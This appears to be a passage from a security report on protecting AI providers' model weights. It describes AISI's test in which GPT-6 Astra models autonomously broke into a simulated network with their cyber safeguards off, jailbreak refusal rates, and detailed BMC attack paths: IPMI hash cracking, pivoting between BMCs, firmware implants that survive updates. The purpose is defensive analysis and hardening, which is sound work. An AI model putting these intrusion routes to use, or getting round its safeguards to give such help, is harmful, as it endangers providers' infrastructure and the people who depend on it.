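The dispute over the rules is harder to settle. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty rules and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its data access to the absolute minimum. Under the May 2026 rules, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. They must avoid reading stored messages and must not inform third parties without written permission. Reaching salaries, transcripts and Slack messages sounds like more than a single proof would need, though a careful tester might have opened just one item of each kind. Officials were also passing Cathedral's report around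 the US government, and neither company has said publicly whether Anthropic had agreed to that.

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes any system that a third party owns or runs, even one under an Anthropic web address. Anthropic has little choice, because it can't authorise strangers to attack another company's product. But the exclusion discourages outsiders from testing the route that Cathedral's agents used, while attackers ignore such boundaries. Anthropic may also pay a researcher only $100 when a third party fixes a flaw after Anthropic has coordinated with it. A provider that wants better information about its suppliers could write joint testing into their contracts.

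### The Zero Energy test

Cathedral's agents had to find a way into a real company, whereas a British test examined what agents can do once they have a way in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

Zero Energy is a simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate login systems for office work, management and research, plus a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection on its computers. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI deliberately left a weak route in earlier simulations but not in this one. Its only instruction to the models was to obtain a scrambled form of the research network's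 main administrator password.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished (an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth), and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Their median times were 15.4 and 42.6 hours, respectively, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

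Twelve successes out of twelve are unlikely to be luck. If the true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect score would happen less than 5% of the time. The models also did original research, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards turned off.
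- No security staff or AI system watched for the attack or responded to it.
- A router error let the models reach protected internal services directly, so they effectively started with a foothold.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that shields stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

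The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. They had no internet access. AISI describes the outcome as "a floor, not a ceiling" because a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved their results.

The test had no response team, which is probably the most important condition to consider when applying its results to a defended provider. A 15-hour run gives responders plenty of time to act if an alert reaches them and they believe it. OpenAI's new target of notifying staff within 30 minutes would leave more than 14 of those hours. But an attacker who expected resistance could work more slowly and quietly, and the test did not measure whether the models can do that. Hugging Face also had monitoring, and its alerts didn't stop the agents in time.

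The safeguards matter most when the attacker is an ordinary customer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded, but a long attack needs many such answers, and each refusal gives OpenAI another reason to examine the account. This protection disappears if someone steals the weights, or if a model that anyone can download reaches the same ability.

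The $168 cost is well below the $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to an amateur. Amateurs normally can't get the unrestricted model this attack needs, but the cost would no longer stop a better-connected attacker from trying again. If active defenders stopped 95% of attempts, one success would take 20 attempts on average and cost $3,360. The defenders' best answer is to close the route each failed attempt used and cancel the credentials it relied on, so that the attacker can't reuse them.

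Experts had designed and reviewed this network, but an error in one router still exposed services that should have been unreachable. This matters because many providers rely on similar network rules to keep intruders away from their BMCs.

### When finding flaws gets cheaper

The test also shows how fast these abilities are changing. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.5 was the second, and AISI took this as a sign that the gains extended beyond one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

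Results on real products are less complete. The testing company Irregular gave models real software and hardware to break. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard tasks rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any task in the most difficult group.

Once a supplier releases a fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, then attack customers who haven't installed it. The NCSC has warned that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a working attack has already fallen to days and could fall to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*. Hiner cites a CrowdStrike figure that attackers go after 88% of known flaws within two days. That figure presumably covers only flaws that attackers use at all, since most known flaws have no recorded attacks.

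Suppose a provider takes 14 days to install a fix and attackers need five days to prepare, so the provider is exposed for nine days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to half a day, the exposure grows to 13.5 days. If the provider then cuts its own time to two days, the exposure falls to 1.5 days. Once attackers need only hours, working faster gains them little, but a provider that still takes weeks can greatly reduce its exposure by installing fixes sooner.

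Fast patching doesn't help against a zero-day, so the developer needs to find the flaw before an attacker does. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and an AI search has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the developer runs the search once and fixes what it finds, about two flaws remain. An attacker with an equally good search then has about an 85% chance of finding at least one of them, assuming each search misses flaws independently of the others. The attacker's chance falls to about 17% if the developer searches twice, and to about 2% after a third search.

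Cheap searches therefore help a developer who runs them repeatedly before release. The developer also has the original source code, which outsiders often lack, and each fix protects every customer who installs it. The calculation overstates the developer's advantage if the developer's searches all miss the same flaws and the attacker has a different tool. It understates that advantage if everyone uses the same model, because the attacker then tends to find only flaws the developer has already fixed.

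Defenders can also get better tools legally through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives those it approves less restricted models. In OpenAI's tests, its specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The advantage lasts only while attackers lack an equally capable model, and a stolen login to an approved account would give them one.

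AISI and the NCSC see three uses for AI in defence: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating attacks, and automating the response. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, they argue that organisations can prepare now in ways that would help defenders keep an advantage. Detection, investigation and automated response matter because nobody will find every flaw.

The argument that defenders gain as much as attackers is strongest for a company that controls its own code, can test it continuously and can install fixes within hours. The NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep up with AI-assisted threats and a large number that don't. A single provider can have both kinds. Its inference software may get a fix the same day, while a sales tool can't be fixed until its supplier releases an update, and a server's BMC can't be fixed until the manufacturer writes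 new firmware and the host installs it on thousands of machines.

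## How remote management interfaces work and why they are dangerous

Outdated firmware on a BMC is a serious weakness because an intruder who takes over the BMC gets its control over the server. The BMC needs enough control to repair the server when everything else has failed.

### A separate computer on the motherboard

*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a conference talk by the founder of the security company runZero, describes the BMC as a separate machine attached to the server. It has its own processor and memory, its own user accounts, and a flash chip that stores its firmware and settings. It runs on standby power whenever the server is plugged in, so it starts before the server does and keeps running after the server shuts down.

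Some BMCs have a dedicated network port with its own cable, so the provider can put them on a separate network with stricter rules. Others share the server's ordinary network card and cable, and whoever wrote the access rules for that cable was probably thinking only of the server. The same BMC can support both, and a user with enough rights can switch between them with a command. A diagram that shows a separate management network may therefore be wrong about some servers.

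The BMC also has an internal connection to the server's operating system. On many models, it accepts commands over this connection without a BMC password, because the designers assumed that anyone who controls the operating system is also allowed to administer the hardware. That assumption fails if a customer or an intruder controls the operating system. Either could create a BMC account and keep it after losing access to the server. Moore notes that companies renting out whole physical servers turn this connection off.

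### IPMI and Redfish

Management software usually reaches the BMC through one of two protocols. The older one, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), dates from 1998 and uses short binary messages. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure machines, describes IPMI as the basis of most remote management products. Redfish, which the industry group DMTF published in 2015, does similar work through encrypted web requests that ordinary programs can easily produce and read. Many servers support both protocols.

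IPMI 2.0 has a design weakness. During a login, the BMC sends a value calculated from the account's password before the client has proved that it knows the password. An attacker can test guesses against that value without contacting the BMC again, so a limit on failed logins doesn't help. Researchers have known about this since 2013. According to Tenable's *IPMI v2.0 Password Hash Disclosure*, no patch exists because the specification requires the exchange. Tenable suggests turning off IPMI over the network where nobody needs it, isolating the interface and using strong passwords.

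Longer passwords take much longer to crack. Some HPE servers left the factory with eight-digit passwords, and a single GPU can try all 100 million possibilities in seconds. At 100 million guesses a second, trying every 16-character password made of letters and digits would take more than ten trillion years. Moore found 694 HPE servers in 84 organisations that still had their factory passwords. Nearly all of these servers were from one older generation.

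IPMI also sorts accounts into permission levels, but these don't always reflect how much harm an account can do. In 19 of the 22 products Moore compared, the firmware listed the server's text console under the lowest level of access, although a device may enforce a stricter rule. Turning IPMI off helps but isn't enough, because Redfish avoids IPMI's password problem but has had serious flaws of its own.

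### How an intruder can use each function

| Function | Why an administrator needs it | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Power control | Restart a frozen server | Halt a training run, or keep the server restarting |
| Remote console | See the screen and type as if at the keyboard, even before the operating system starts | Change start-up settings and get into the operating system without its password |
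| Virtual disk | Install or repair an operating system from a file on the network | Start the server from other software and read or alter unencrypted disks |
| Firmware updates | Fix flaws in the BMC and in the server's start-up firmware | Install altered firmware that preserves the intruder's access |
| Hardware settings | Monitor temperature and adjust power limits | Slow the processor, or damage parts with the wrong voltage |
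| Accounts and logs | Add staff and review faults | Create a hidden account and clear the record of it |

Encrypting the weights on a server's disk limits what an intruder can get by starting the server from a virtual disk. The intruder finds only unreadable files, and the restart clears the readable copy from memory. The greater danger is that the altered server rejoins the cluster and the key management system releases the key to it as usual. A provider can prevent this by requiring each server to prove what software it started with before it receives a key.

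According to SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA warn that an intruder with access to the BMC could disable *secure boot*, which lets a server start only approved software, or the security chip that records how the server started. The intruder might also plant code that goes undetected by checks based on this chip.

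An unexpected server restart is a warning sign that is easy to overlook. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware fails daily, and sometimes hourly, in the densest AI data centres. When another server restarts, staff have little reason to suspect an intruder unless they check whether anyone ordered the restart.

### NVIDIA's attack on a BMC

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers tried to get from a BMC into the server it managed. They studied BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI) that many server manufacturers use. Without access to the source code, they found 18 flaws and wrote working exploits for nine of them.

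Some of the flaws exposed passwords or sensitive files, and one let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. The firmware lacked several memory-error protections that are standard on modern computers, which made the exploits much easier to write.

From the BMC, the researchers changed how the server started and obtained a command line on its operating system without knowing any of its passwords. The server's disk was unencrypted and its secure boot was off, so a careful provider's machine would have been harder to attack. But they also confirmed that they could turn secure boot off from the BMC by changing the contents of the chip that stores the server's start-up settings. A provider that relies on secure boot therefore has to stop the BMC from turning it off.

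NVIDIA gave AMI detailed reports, and AMI fixed the flaws and coordinated the updates with its other customers. The researchers presented the work at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. By then, the firmware was running in data centres across the industry.

### Why the operating system can't see an intruder in the BMC

Security software on a server runs on the main processor, where it can inspect the operating system's files, programs and connections. The BMC's programs run on a different chip with separate memory, so the security software can't examine them. The BMC's network traffic also bypasses the operating system. Even when the BMC and the operating system use the same network cable, the network card separates their traffic using the BMC's address.

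The BMC can sometimes read parts of the server's memory. In 2019, researchers showed that they could do this through HPE and Dell BMCs without the operating system being able to detect it. They used this to recover the encryption keys from an HPE server that the NotPetya malware had locked. An intruder could look for other secrets in the same way, although some servers can be set to block this access.

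A provider can monitor the management network from its switches. BMC traffic should be fairly regular, so a BMC that suddenly connects to hundreds of others ought to stand out. Monitoring is much less likely to reveal altered firmware that sends no unusual traffic. Eclypsium, a firmware security company that sells tools for this problem, claims too broadly in *A Historic First* that network monitoring cannot detect a compromised BMC.

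### Why reinstalling the server doesn't help

Reinstalling a server's operating system changes only its disk. The BMC's firmware, settings and accounts are stored on a separate chip, so they survive both a reinstall and a disk replacement. An intruder may also have used the BMC to alter the server's start-up firmware, which is not stored on the disk either.

Malware in a BMC can survive a firmware update because the BMC usually installs the update and reports the result itself. In 2021, researchers described iLOBleed, malware that infected HPE BMCs. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, the malware simulated the update and stayed in place. It could also wipe the server's disks on command.

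A better defence checks the firmware from outside the BMC. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a *hardware root of trust*, a component that attackers can't alter and that verifies software before it runs. It protects the BMC only if it checks the BMC's firmware as well as the server's. Without one, a technician may have to rewrite the chip directly or replace the motherboard to be sure the malware is gone.

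Altered firmware is a particular problem when servers pass from one customer to another. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that a customer who rented a whole physical server could leave malicious BMC firmware in it for the next customer, a weakness it named Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware and added a BMC account, then returned the server and rented it again. IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but not the firmware change.

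IBM responded by rewriting the BMC firmware between customers, even on servers that already reported the latest version. This would remove a simple implant, but not necessarily one like iLOBleed if the new firmware had to go through the infected BMC.

A model company that rents a whole server may therefore inherit firmware changes made by an earlier customer. Before loading weights, the company needs evidence that the host has checked the firmware independently.

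### Switches, power units and fleet consoles

Much of the other equipment in a data centre has similar interfaces. A network switch's management interface can redirect traffic or cut servers off. A managed power unit can turn off a whole rack, including the BMCs that an administrator would use to investigate. A *serial console server* connects an administrator to the text consoles of many devices, so one stolen login may give access to all of them. Moore's scan of the public internet found 83,659 BMCs, 6,345 serial console servers and 875 power units.

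The software that manages a whole fleet is an even more attractive target. HPE's OneView controls servers, storage, networks and firmware from one place. In January 2026, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a OneView flaw that let them run code without logging in, according to Tech Newsday's *U.S. CISA warns of actively exploited bug in HPE OneView* (2026). An intruder in such a console does not need to break into each BMC, because the console already has the necessary access.

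Flaws can also create a path from the control plane to the management plane. Ironic, part of the open-source cloud software OpenStack, prepares physical servers for users. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) warns that a user with permission to deploy a server could send commands to its BMC. This fairly ordinary permission could therefore give someone control over the hardware until the operator installed the corrected version.

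Cisco fixed several flaws in its own BMC in 2026. The worst had a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and let an outsider change any user's password, including an administrator's. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* lists the affected products. They include appliances that control data centre networks, because Cisco builds these appliances on servers that contain its BMC. A provider might depend on one of these appliances to isolate its other BMCs.

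### The flaw in AMI's MegaRAC

On 11 March 2025, AMI's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025) disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in MegaRAC, the company's BMC software. The BMC could accept a remote attacker's request as if it came from a trusted source, giving the attacker full administrative control without a password.

AMI rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity. An attacker could exploit it easily over a network, without a login or any action by a user, and the damage could spread beyond the BMC. The flaw affected MegaRAC SPx 12.x releases before 12.7 and 13.x releases before 13.5.

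Eclypsium, which discovered the flaw, confirmed that it affected servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reports that AMI's BMC software, MegaRAC, runs on millions of devices from these and other manufacturers, including NVIDIA, though not every product was necessarily vulnerable. Eclypsium found more than 1,000 MegaRAC interfaces on the public internet. Many more were probably within reach of intruders already inside a company's network.

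The consequences range from theft to destruction. An attacker could install malware, alter firmware or damage the motherboard by changing its voltages. Eclypsium also warned that, in the worst case, an intruder could use one BMC to send commands to others on the same network, forcing thousands of servers to restart continually until someone went to the machines. How far such an attack could spread depends on how well the operator has separated the BMCs.

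The flaw closely resembles CVE-2023-34329, another MegaRAC login bypass, which Eclypsium disclosed in 2023. When the newer flaw became public, investigators had not established whether AMI's earlier fix was incomplete or the problem was new. Either way, operators who had installed the 2023 fix still needed the 2025 one.

AMI had a patch ready when the flaw was disclosed, but each server manufacturer had to build it into its own firmware, and each operator then had to install that firmware. CISA (2025) confirmed on 25 June, 106 days after the disclosure, that attackers were exploiting the flaw. It was the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists 16 July as the deadline for US federal agencies to apply the fix or stop using the product.

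Little is publicly known about the attacks. Freed (2025), in *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Flaws in AMI, D-Link, and Fortinet Devices*, wrote the next day that their scope and the people behind them were unknown. The official record of the flaw, last updated in February 2026, names no attackers or victims, so outsiders can't tell whether AI providers were among the targets. Eclypsium suspects that state-backed groups are interested in BMCs, partly because such groups have been attacking other network equipment. This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the attackers. Victims may also have missed attacks, since few organisations inspect their BMC firmware.

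### Flaws found since then

In August 2026, runZero announced new flaws in BMC software from AMI, Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Fujitsu and H3C, in Raritan power equipment, and in the open-source OpenBMC. Moore's team had used language models to examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, and the work consumed 38 billion tokens in a month. The team confirmed 123 flaws, 23 of which it rated critical or high. Most require a working login, but the team also found four sequences of flaws, in three vendors' software, that give an intruder administrator rights without a login.

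Moore also gave the same piece of HPE firmware to eight language models. All eight found six of the 12 problems the team was tracking, but another was found by only one model. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to search their firmware with more than one model.

The team estimated that attackers could get into 23% of the management devices on the public internet without a password, up from 2% when it counted only previously known flaws. In a sample from corporate networks, the same change raised the estimate from 8% to 29%. The public figure includes many decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers, and without them it is also about 29%. The devices inside corporate networks were about as easy to break into as those outside, so their owners were relying on the network to keep attackers away.

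OpenBMC matters particularly to AI providers because large cloud companies, NVIDIA and other manufacturers use it. Anyone can inspect its code, but a flaw in it can affect many brands at once. In September, a runZero post by todb (2026), also titled *Lights Out*, reported critical OpenBMC flaws that let attackers bypass the login or gain extra rights. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* describes another flaw, which let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators. A monitoring program often has such an account, so its password needs as much protection as an administrator's until the operator installs the fix.

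### The standard defences and their limits

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 23-02, from June 2023, covers management interfaces that anyone on the internet can reach. It gives US federal civilian agencies 14 days after finding one, or hearing about it from CISA, to take it off the internet or put it behind a separate access control. This stops the easiest attacks. But the directive doesn't bind private companies, and it doesn't cover a BMC that only an internal network can reach. Intruders may still get into that network, as the router error in the Zero Energy test showed.

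The NSA and CISA published broader advice the same month. They tell organisations to replace default passwords, put BMCs on an isolated virtual network, limit connections to them, install firmware updates and monitor the firmware for changes. They also recommend running sensitive work on servers that can check the BMC's integrity, and securing unused BMCs because someone may connect one by accident.

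These measures are sensible, and the agencies say many organisations neglect even the minimum. But at the scale of an AI data centre, even a provider that updated 99.9% of its 64,000 BMCs would have 64 left with the old firmware. If all the BMCs can reach each other on one virtual network, an intruder who gets into any of those 64 can start attacking the rest. The provider can reduce this risk by blocking connections between BMCs and giving each one a different password.

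SP 800-239, NIST's draft on AI data centres by Guo and Tomlinson, calls threats to firmware among the most significant that these sites face. Its short section on BMCs explains what the controllers can do and lists weaknesses that closely match those in NVIDIA's study. The draft's recommendations include a hardware root of trust and a "zero trust" design, which checks every request even if it comes from inside the network. Both would help, but the recommendations don't mention BMCs by name or explain how to apply zero trust to a controller that can't support modern login systems.

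The Foundation for American Innovation goes further and recommends treating the management plane as a "Tier-0" network. Security teams use this term for the systems that control everything else, such as the main login service. Administrators of a Tier-0 system normally use separate accounts, and computers that they don't use for email or web browsing. The foundation also wants providers to secure every route to the BMCs, monitor them where possible and vet the companies that supply firmware. It calls the management plane a "blast radius multiplier" because one break-in can spread across a cluster.

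This is the right priority for equipment that can override secure boot and survive a reinstallation. But it is easiest to follow at the sites the foundation studied, where one company owns the data centre and uses it alone to train models. A company that rents its servers has to persuade the host to treat the BMCs this way. Vetting suppliers is also difficult when only a few companies make the hardware. NVIDIA advises customers to demand basic memory protections in BMC firmware, but a buyer with no alternative supplier can't easily refuse a product that lacks them.

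An intruder who takes over a jump host or an administrator's dedicated computer still has a route to the BMCs, unless the provider has removed all remote access.

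## How management is restricted to people at the machine

A provider can remove remote access by making a management interface accept commands only through a port or control on the machine itself, an arrangement called *local-only management*. An attacker with no network path to an interface can't exploit a flaw in it, even a flaw that nobody else has found. Patches fix only known flaws, and they take time to install. The discoverers of the 2025 MegaRAC flaw told The Hacker News that operators had to take servers out of service to patch it.

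A remote attack on a BMC needs both a path to it and a working exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder on the office network has a 10% chance of finding a path and a 50% chance of having an exploit that works. The attack then succeeds 5% of the time. If AI tools made a working exploit certain, it would succeed 10% of the time. With no path, the chance would be zero in both cases. Local-only management should therefore still protect BMCs as flaws become easier to find, while a provider that relies on patching has to patch faster and faster. The main difficulty is making sure that no path is left.

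### From the internet to the machine

Providers can restrict management in steps, each of which reduces the number of places where a stolen password or an exploit will work.

Anyone can try to attack an interface on the public internet. CISA's *BOD 23-02*, the US directive on exposed interfaces, lets agencies move the interface to an internal network. CISA recommends an isolated network, but agencies may use the same one as their office staff. CISA prefers a separate checkpoint that approves or refuses each request before it reaches the interface, so administrators can still connect over the internet. This makes sense if an intruder may already be on the internal network, but it works only if the checkpoint has no serious flaws of its own.

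The next step is to put one checkpoint in front of all the BMCs, either a jump host or a *virtual private network* (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets approved users into a private network. If only 50 of a company's 5,000 employees can use the jump host, an intruder needs one of 50 accounts instead of one of 5,000. But the checkpoint can also be attacked, because it is a machine on a network. CISA's directive covers the management interfaces of VPN equipment as well as those of servers, because attackers have used insecure network devices to get into whole organisations.

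The provider can also give management traffic its own logical or physical network. The NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) compares the two. A logical network shares cables and switches with production traffic, and the switches' settings keep the two kinds of traffic apart. This is cheaper, but a mistake in the settings can send management traffic over the production network. The NSA also warns that if both networks use the same login server, an intruder can take it over from the production side and cross to the management side, a design flaw that network owners often overlook.

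A separate physical network has its own cables, switches and servers, and the administrators' workstations connect to nothing else. The NSA considers this the most secure design but warns that it can be expensive. If the network does not extend outside the building, an engineer has to come to the site but can still administer every server from one desk.

Cloudflare, which runs data centres in many countries, confines each out-of-band network to a single data centre but lets administrators connect through jump hosts and a login service. A break-in at one site shouldn't give an intruder direct access to BMCs at the others, but an intruder who took over the login service might still reach several sites.

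The fifth step removes the management network, so a technician has to connect a laptop to a console port on the machine. For critical devices such as the firewalls at a network's edge, the NSA recommends using only serial connections or console switches, which gather many serial lines in one place. A serial line carries text instead of network traffic, so an infected device can't use it to attack the rest of the management network. But if administrators can reach the console switch over a network, they can still manage the machines remotely, through the switch instead of the BMC.

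The last step is to require a *physical presence check* for the most sensitive actions, such as rewriting firmware. Even someone who has logged in must press a button, move a jumper (a small connector on the circuit board) or do something else that software can't do.

### The route from inside the server

The table compares these configurations. It assumes that the provider has taken no other measures and that the BMC accepts commands from the server's operating system, as many models do.

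| Configuration | Internet | Office network | Neighbouring BMC | Server's own operating system | Physical port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the internet | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Behind a VPN or jump host | Only through the checkpoint | Only through the checkpoint | Open | Open | Open |
| Separate logical network | Closed | Closed, unless a setting is wrong or the networks share a server | Open, unless the switches block it | Open | Open |
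| Separate physical network inside the building | Closed | Closed, unless a machine joins the two networks | Open, unless the switches block it | Open | Open |
| Console port only | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Console port plus a hardware presence check | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed for the checked actions | Open to a person who can perform the check |

Closing the network port does not prevent all remote access to the BMC, though people often assume it does. A remote intruder who has taken over the server's operating system, for example through a flaw in the inference software, can send commands to the BMC from inside the machine.

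According to NIST's record, the MegaRAC flaw also let an attacker get past the login through the Redfish Host Interface, the internal link between the server and its BMC. The Hacker News reported that an attacker could use either this link or the remote interface. Unplugging the management cables would have stopped attacks over the management network, but a compromised operating system could still have taken over its own BMC.

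*The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a 2018 paper from the Black Hat security conference, covers attacks from a server to its BMC, from a BMC to its server, and from one BMC to another. An intruder could combine them by entering one server, taking over its BMC, crossing the management network to a second BMC, and taking control of the server attached to it. Unplugging the management cables prevents the crossing and limits the damage to one machine, which is a large benefit at a site with tens of thousands of BMCs.

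Unplugging the management network cables helps much less if the intruder already controls the job scheduler. Someone who can run a program with administrator rights on 10,000 servers can attack their baseboard management controllers (BMCs) from the inside, without using the management network. For a provider that worries about stolen scheduler accounts, closing the link between each server and its BMC may therefore matter more than unplugging the cables.

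Some BMCs have a setting that turns the internal link off or restricts the commands it accepts. A provider can also run customers' work in virtual machines, which normally have no access to the link, so a customer would have to break out of the virtual machine before attacking the BMC. Cloudflare treats its BMCs' local and remote interfaces as separate problems, which is right because fixing one doesn't fix the other.

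The provider also has to find every baseboard management controller (BMC). A GB200 server has three, so turning off the main BMC's network port and internal link still leaves the two on the server's network cards.

### Settings that software can reverse

Some ways of disabling access to a BMC are easy to undo. If the provider only removes the program that lets the operating system talk to the BMC, an intruder with administrator rights can reinstall it. If the provider turns off a port in the BMC's settings, anyone who gains control of the BMC can turn it back on. NVIDIA's researchers showed how little protection a software setting can offer by turning off a server's secure boot from its BMC.

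Disabling the port on the network switch is better because an intruder would have to break into the switch as well as the BMC. Unplugging the cable is stronger still, since no command can reconnect it. A hardware switch gives similar protection if it physically breaks the connection. If it only signals the firmware to ignore commands, an intruder may be able to get around it through a flaw in the firmware.

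Unplugging the management cable doesn't always isolate a BMC. Some Supermicro servers have a "failover" setting that makes the BMC use one of the server's ordinary network ports when it finds no cable in its own. Pulling out the cable could therefore move the BMC onto the production network. The provider has to turn failover off before unplugging the cable, and then check that the BMC doesn't answer on any of the server's other ports.

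A technician may also reconnect the cable by mistake, for instance after replacing a motherboard. Spot checks are a poor way to catch this at a large site. If a provider inspected 3,000 servers at random and found no reconnected cables, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one server in 1,000 had one, but at a site with 64,000 BMCs that could still leave more than 60 connected.

Automated checks can cover the whole site. A network switch can report which of its ports have something plugged in, and a test program on each server can try to contact the BMC over the internal link and raise an alert if the BMC responds. An intruder who controls the server could fake a passing result, so the provider should run the test when it first sets up the server and after every reinstallation.

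### Actions that require someone's hand

Physical presence checks are older than AI data centres. Computers, phones and banks use many kinds, some of which prove that a person is at the machine, while others prove only that there is a person, who could be anywhere.

The *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), the security chip that records how a computer started, also stores cryptographic keys. Clearing the TPM destroys them, so malware could clear it to lock people out of their data. On many PCs, a program in the operating system can request a clear, but the start-up firmware carries it out only if the user presses a key during the next restart. The operating system isn't running at that point, so malware in it can't fake the keypress.

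This "physical presence" check works well on a laptop but much less well on a server with a remote console. The BMC can imitate a keyboard before the operating system starts, and the firmware may be unable to tell its keystrokes from those of a person in the room. An intruder who controls the BMC could therefore pass the check over a network. Some manufacturers also let companies turn off the prompt, because visiting every computer would be slow. An older version of the TPM standard allowed a separate electrical signal to show presence, which a BMC can't fake unless someone has wired the BMC to it.

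*Write protection* uses a signal of this kind to guard firmware. The memory chip that stores the firmware has a pin that controls whether software can change the chip's protection settings. On early Chromebook laptops, a screw on the circuit board kept these settings locked. To rewrite the protected firmware, the owner had to open the case and remove the screw.

Google protected only part of the firmware this way. The protected part checks the signature on the rest before running it, so Google can still fix most of the firmware remotely. BMC manufacturers could use the same design to let a provider install urgent patches without sending a technician to every server. The provider would still need to visit the machines to fix a flaw in the protected part, and the design wouldn't stop an attacker who had stolen the manufacturer's signing key.

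A *security key* is a small device, often the size of a USB stick, that helps its owner log in. It holds a secret that never leaves the device, and it signs a login request only after someone touches it. An intruder who has an engineer's password and controls their laptop still can't touch the key. Security keys are a strong, cheap defence for a jump host.

A touch on a security key shows only that someone is near the key. The engineer may be at home, hundreds of kilometres from the server. Most keys have no screen, so the engineer can't see what the touch will approve. Malware on the laptop could wait until the engineer logs in to something harmless, then send the key a different request. A provider that asks for a touch dozens of times a day makes this attack easier, because its engineers get used to touching the key without thinking.

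The strictest checks protect keys that other systems depend on. A *hardware security module* is a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key without revealing it. A *key ceremony* is a scripted meeting at which several people unlock the module. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, holds these ceremonies about four times a year for the root key used to secure the domain name system.

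The ceremonies take place at one of two guarded sites in the United States. Each site has seven trusted volunteers who hold credentials for its modules, and at least three must take part. This minimum prevents a thief with two credentials from using the key, and lets ICANN hold a ceremony even if it loses four. The module has no network connection, so staff bring the data that needs signing on a USB drive, check its hash against the sender's copy, and take the signatures away on another drive. ICANN publishes video of the whole event. In February 2020, it postponed one ceremony by several days because a safe wouldn't open.

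A provider couldn't hold a ceremony for every server repair, but it could hold one to sign each firmware release. Its BMCs would then accept only releases signed by both the provider and the manufacturer. One ceremony would cover the whole fleet, and the updates could travel over the network. This isn't local-only management, because nobody visits the servers. It would prevent an intruder with an administrator's password from installing altered firmware through the normal update process, but not from using the console, turning off the power or exploiting a flaw in the BMC's signature check.

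### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their draft standard for SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale. They published it in March 2026 for a task force that includes people from AI labs, governments and data centre companies. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants US labs to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It mainly considers a lab that uses its models internally to automate AI research, rather than one that serves the public.

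The draft starts with an *air gap*, meaning the lab's SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. The network can still cover several sites, so researchers might work in a secure office in San Francisco and connect to a data centre elsewhere over an encrypted line. Each line passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

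This network contains *weight enclaves*, which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave must fit in one facility and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave. Researchers outside an enclave can send requests to its models and receive answers through a controlled boundary. The draft's bandwidth limit applies at this boundary, so larger transfers must use encrypted physical media.

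Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so an engineer can't log in and try out commands. The wider network has looser rules because researchers need to experiment. Models there can write and run experiments without full human review, as long as the code stays in a confined environment.

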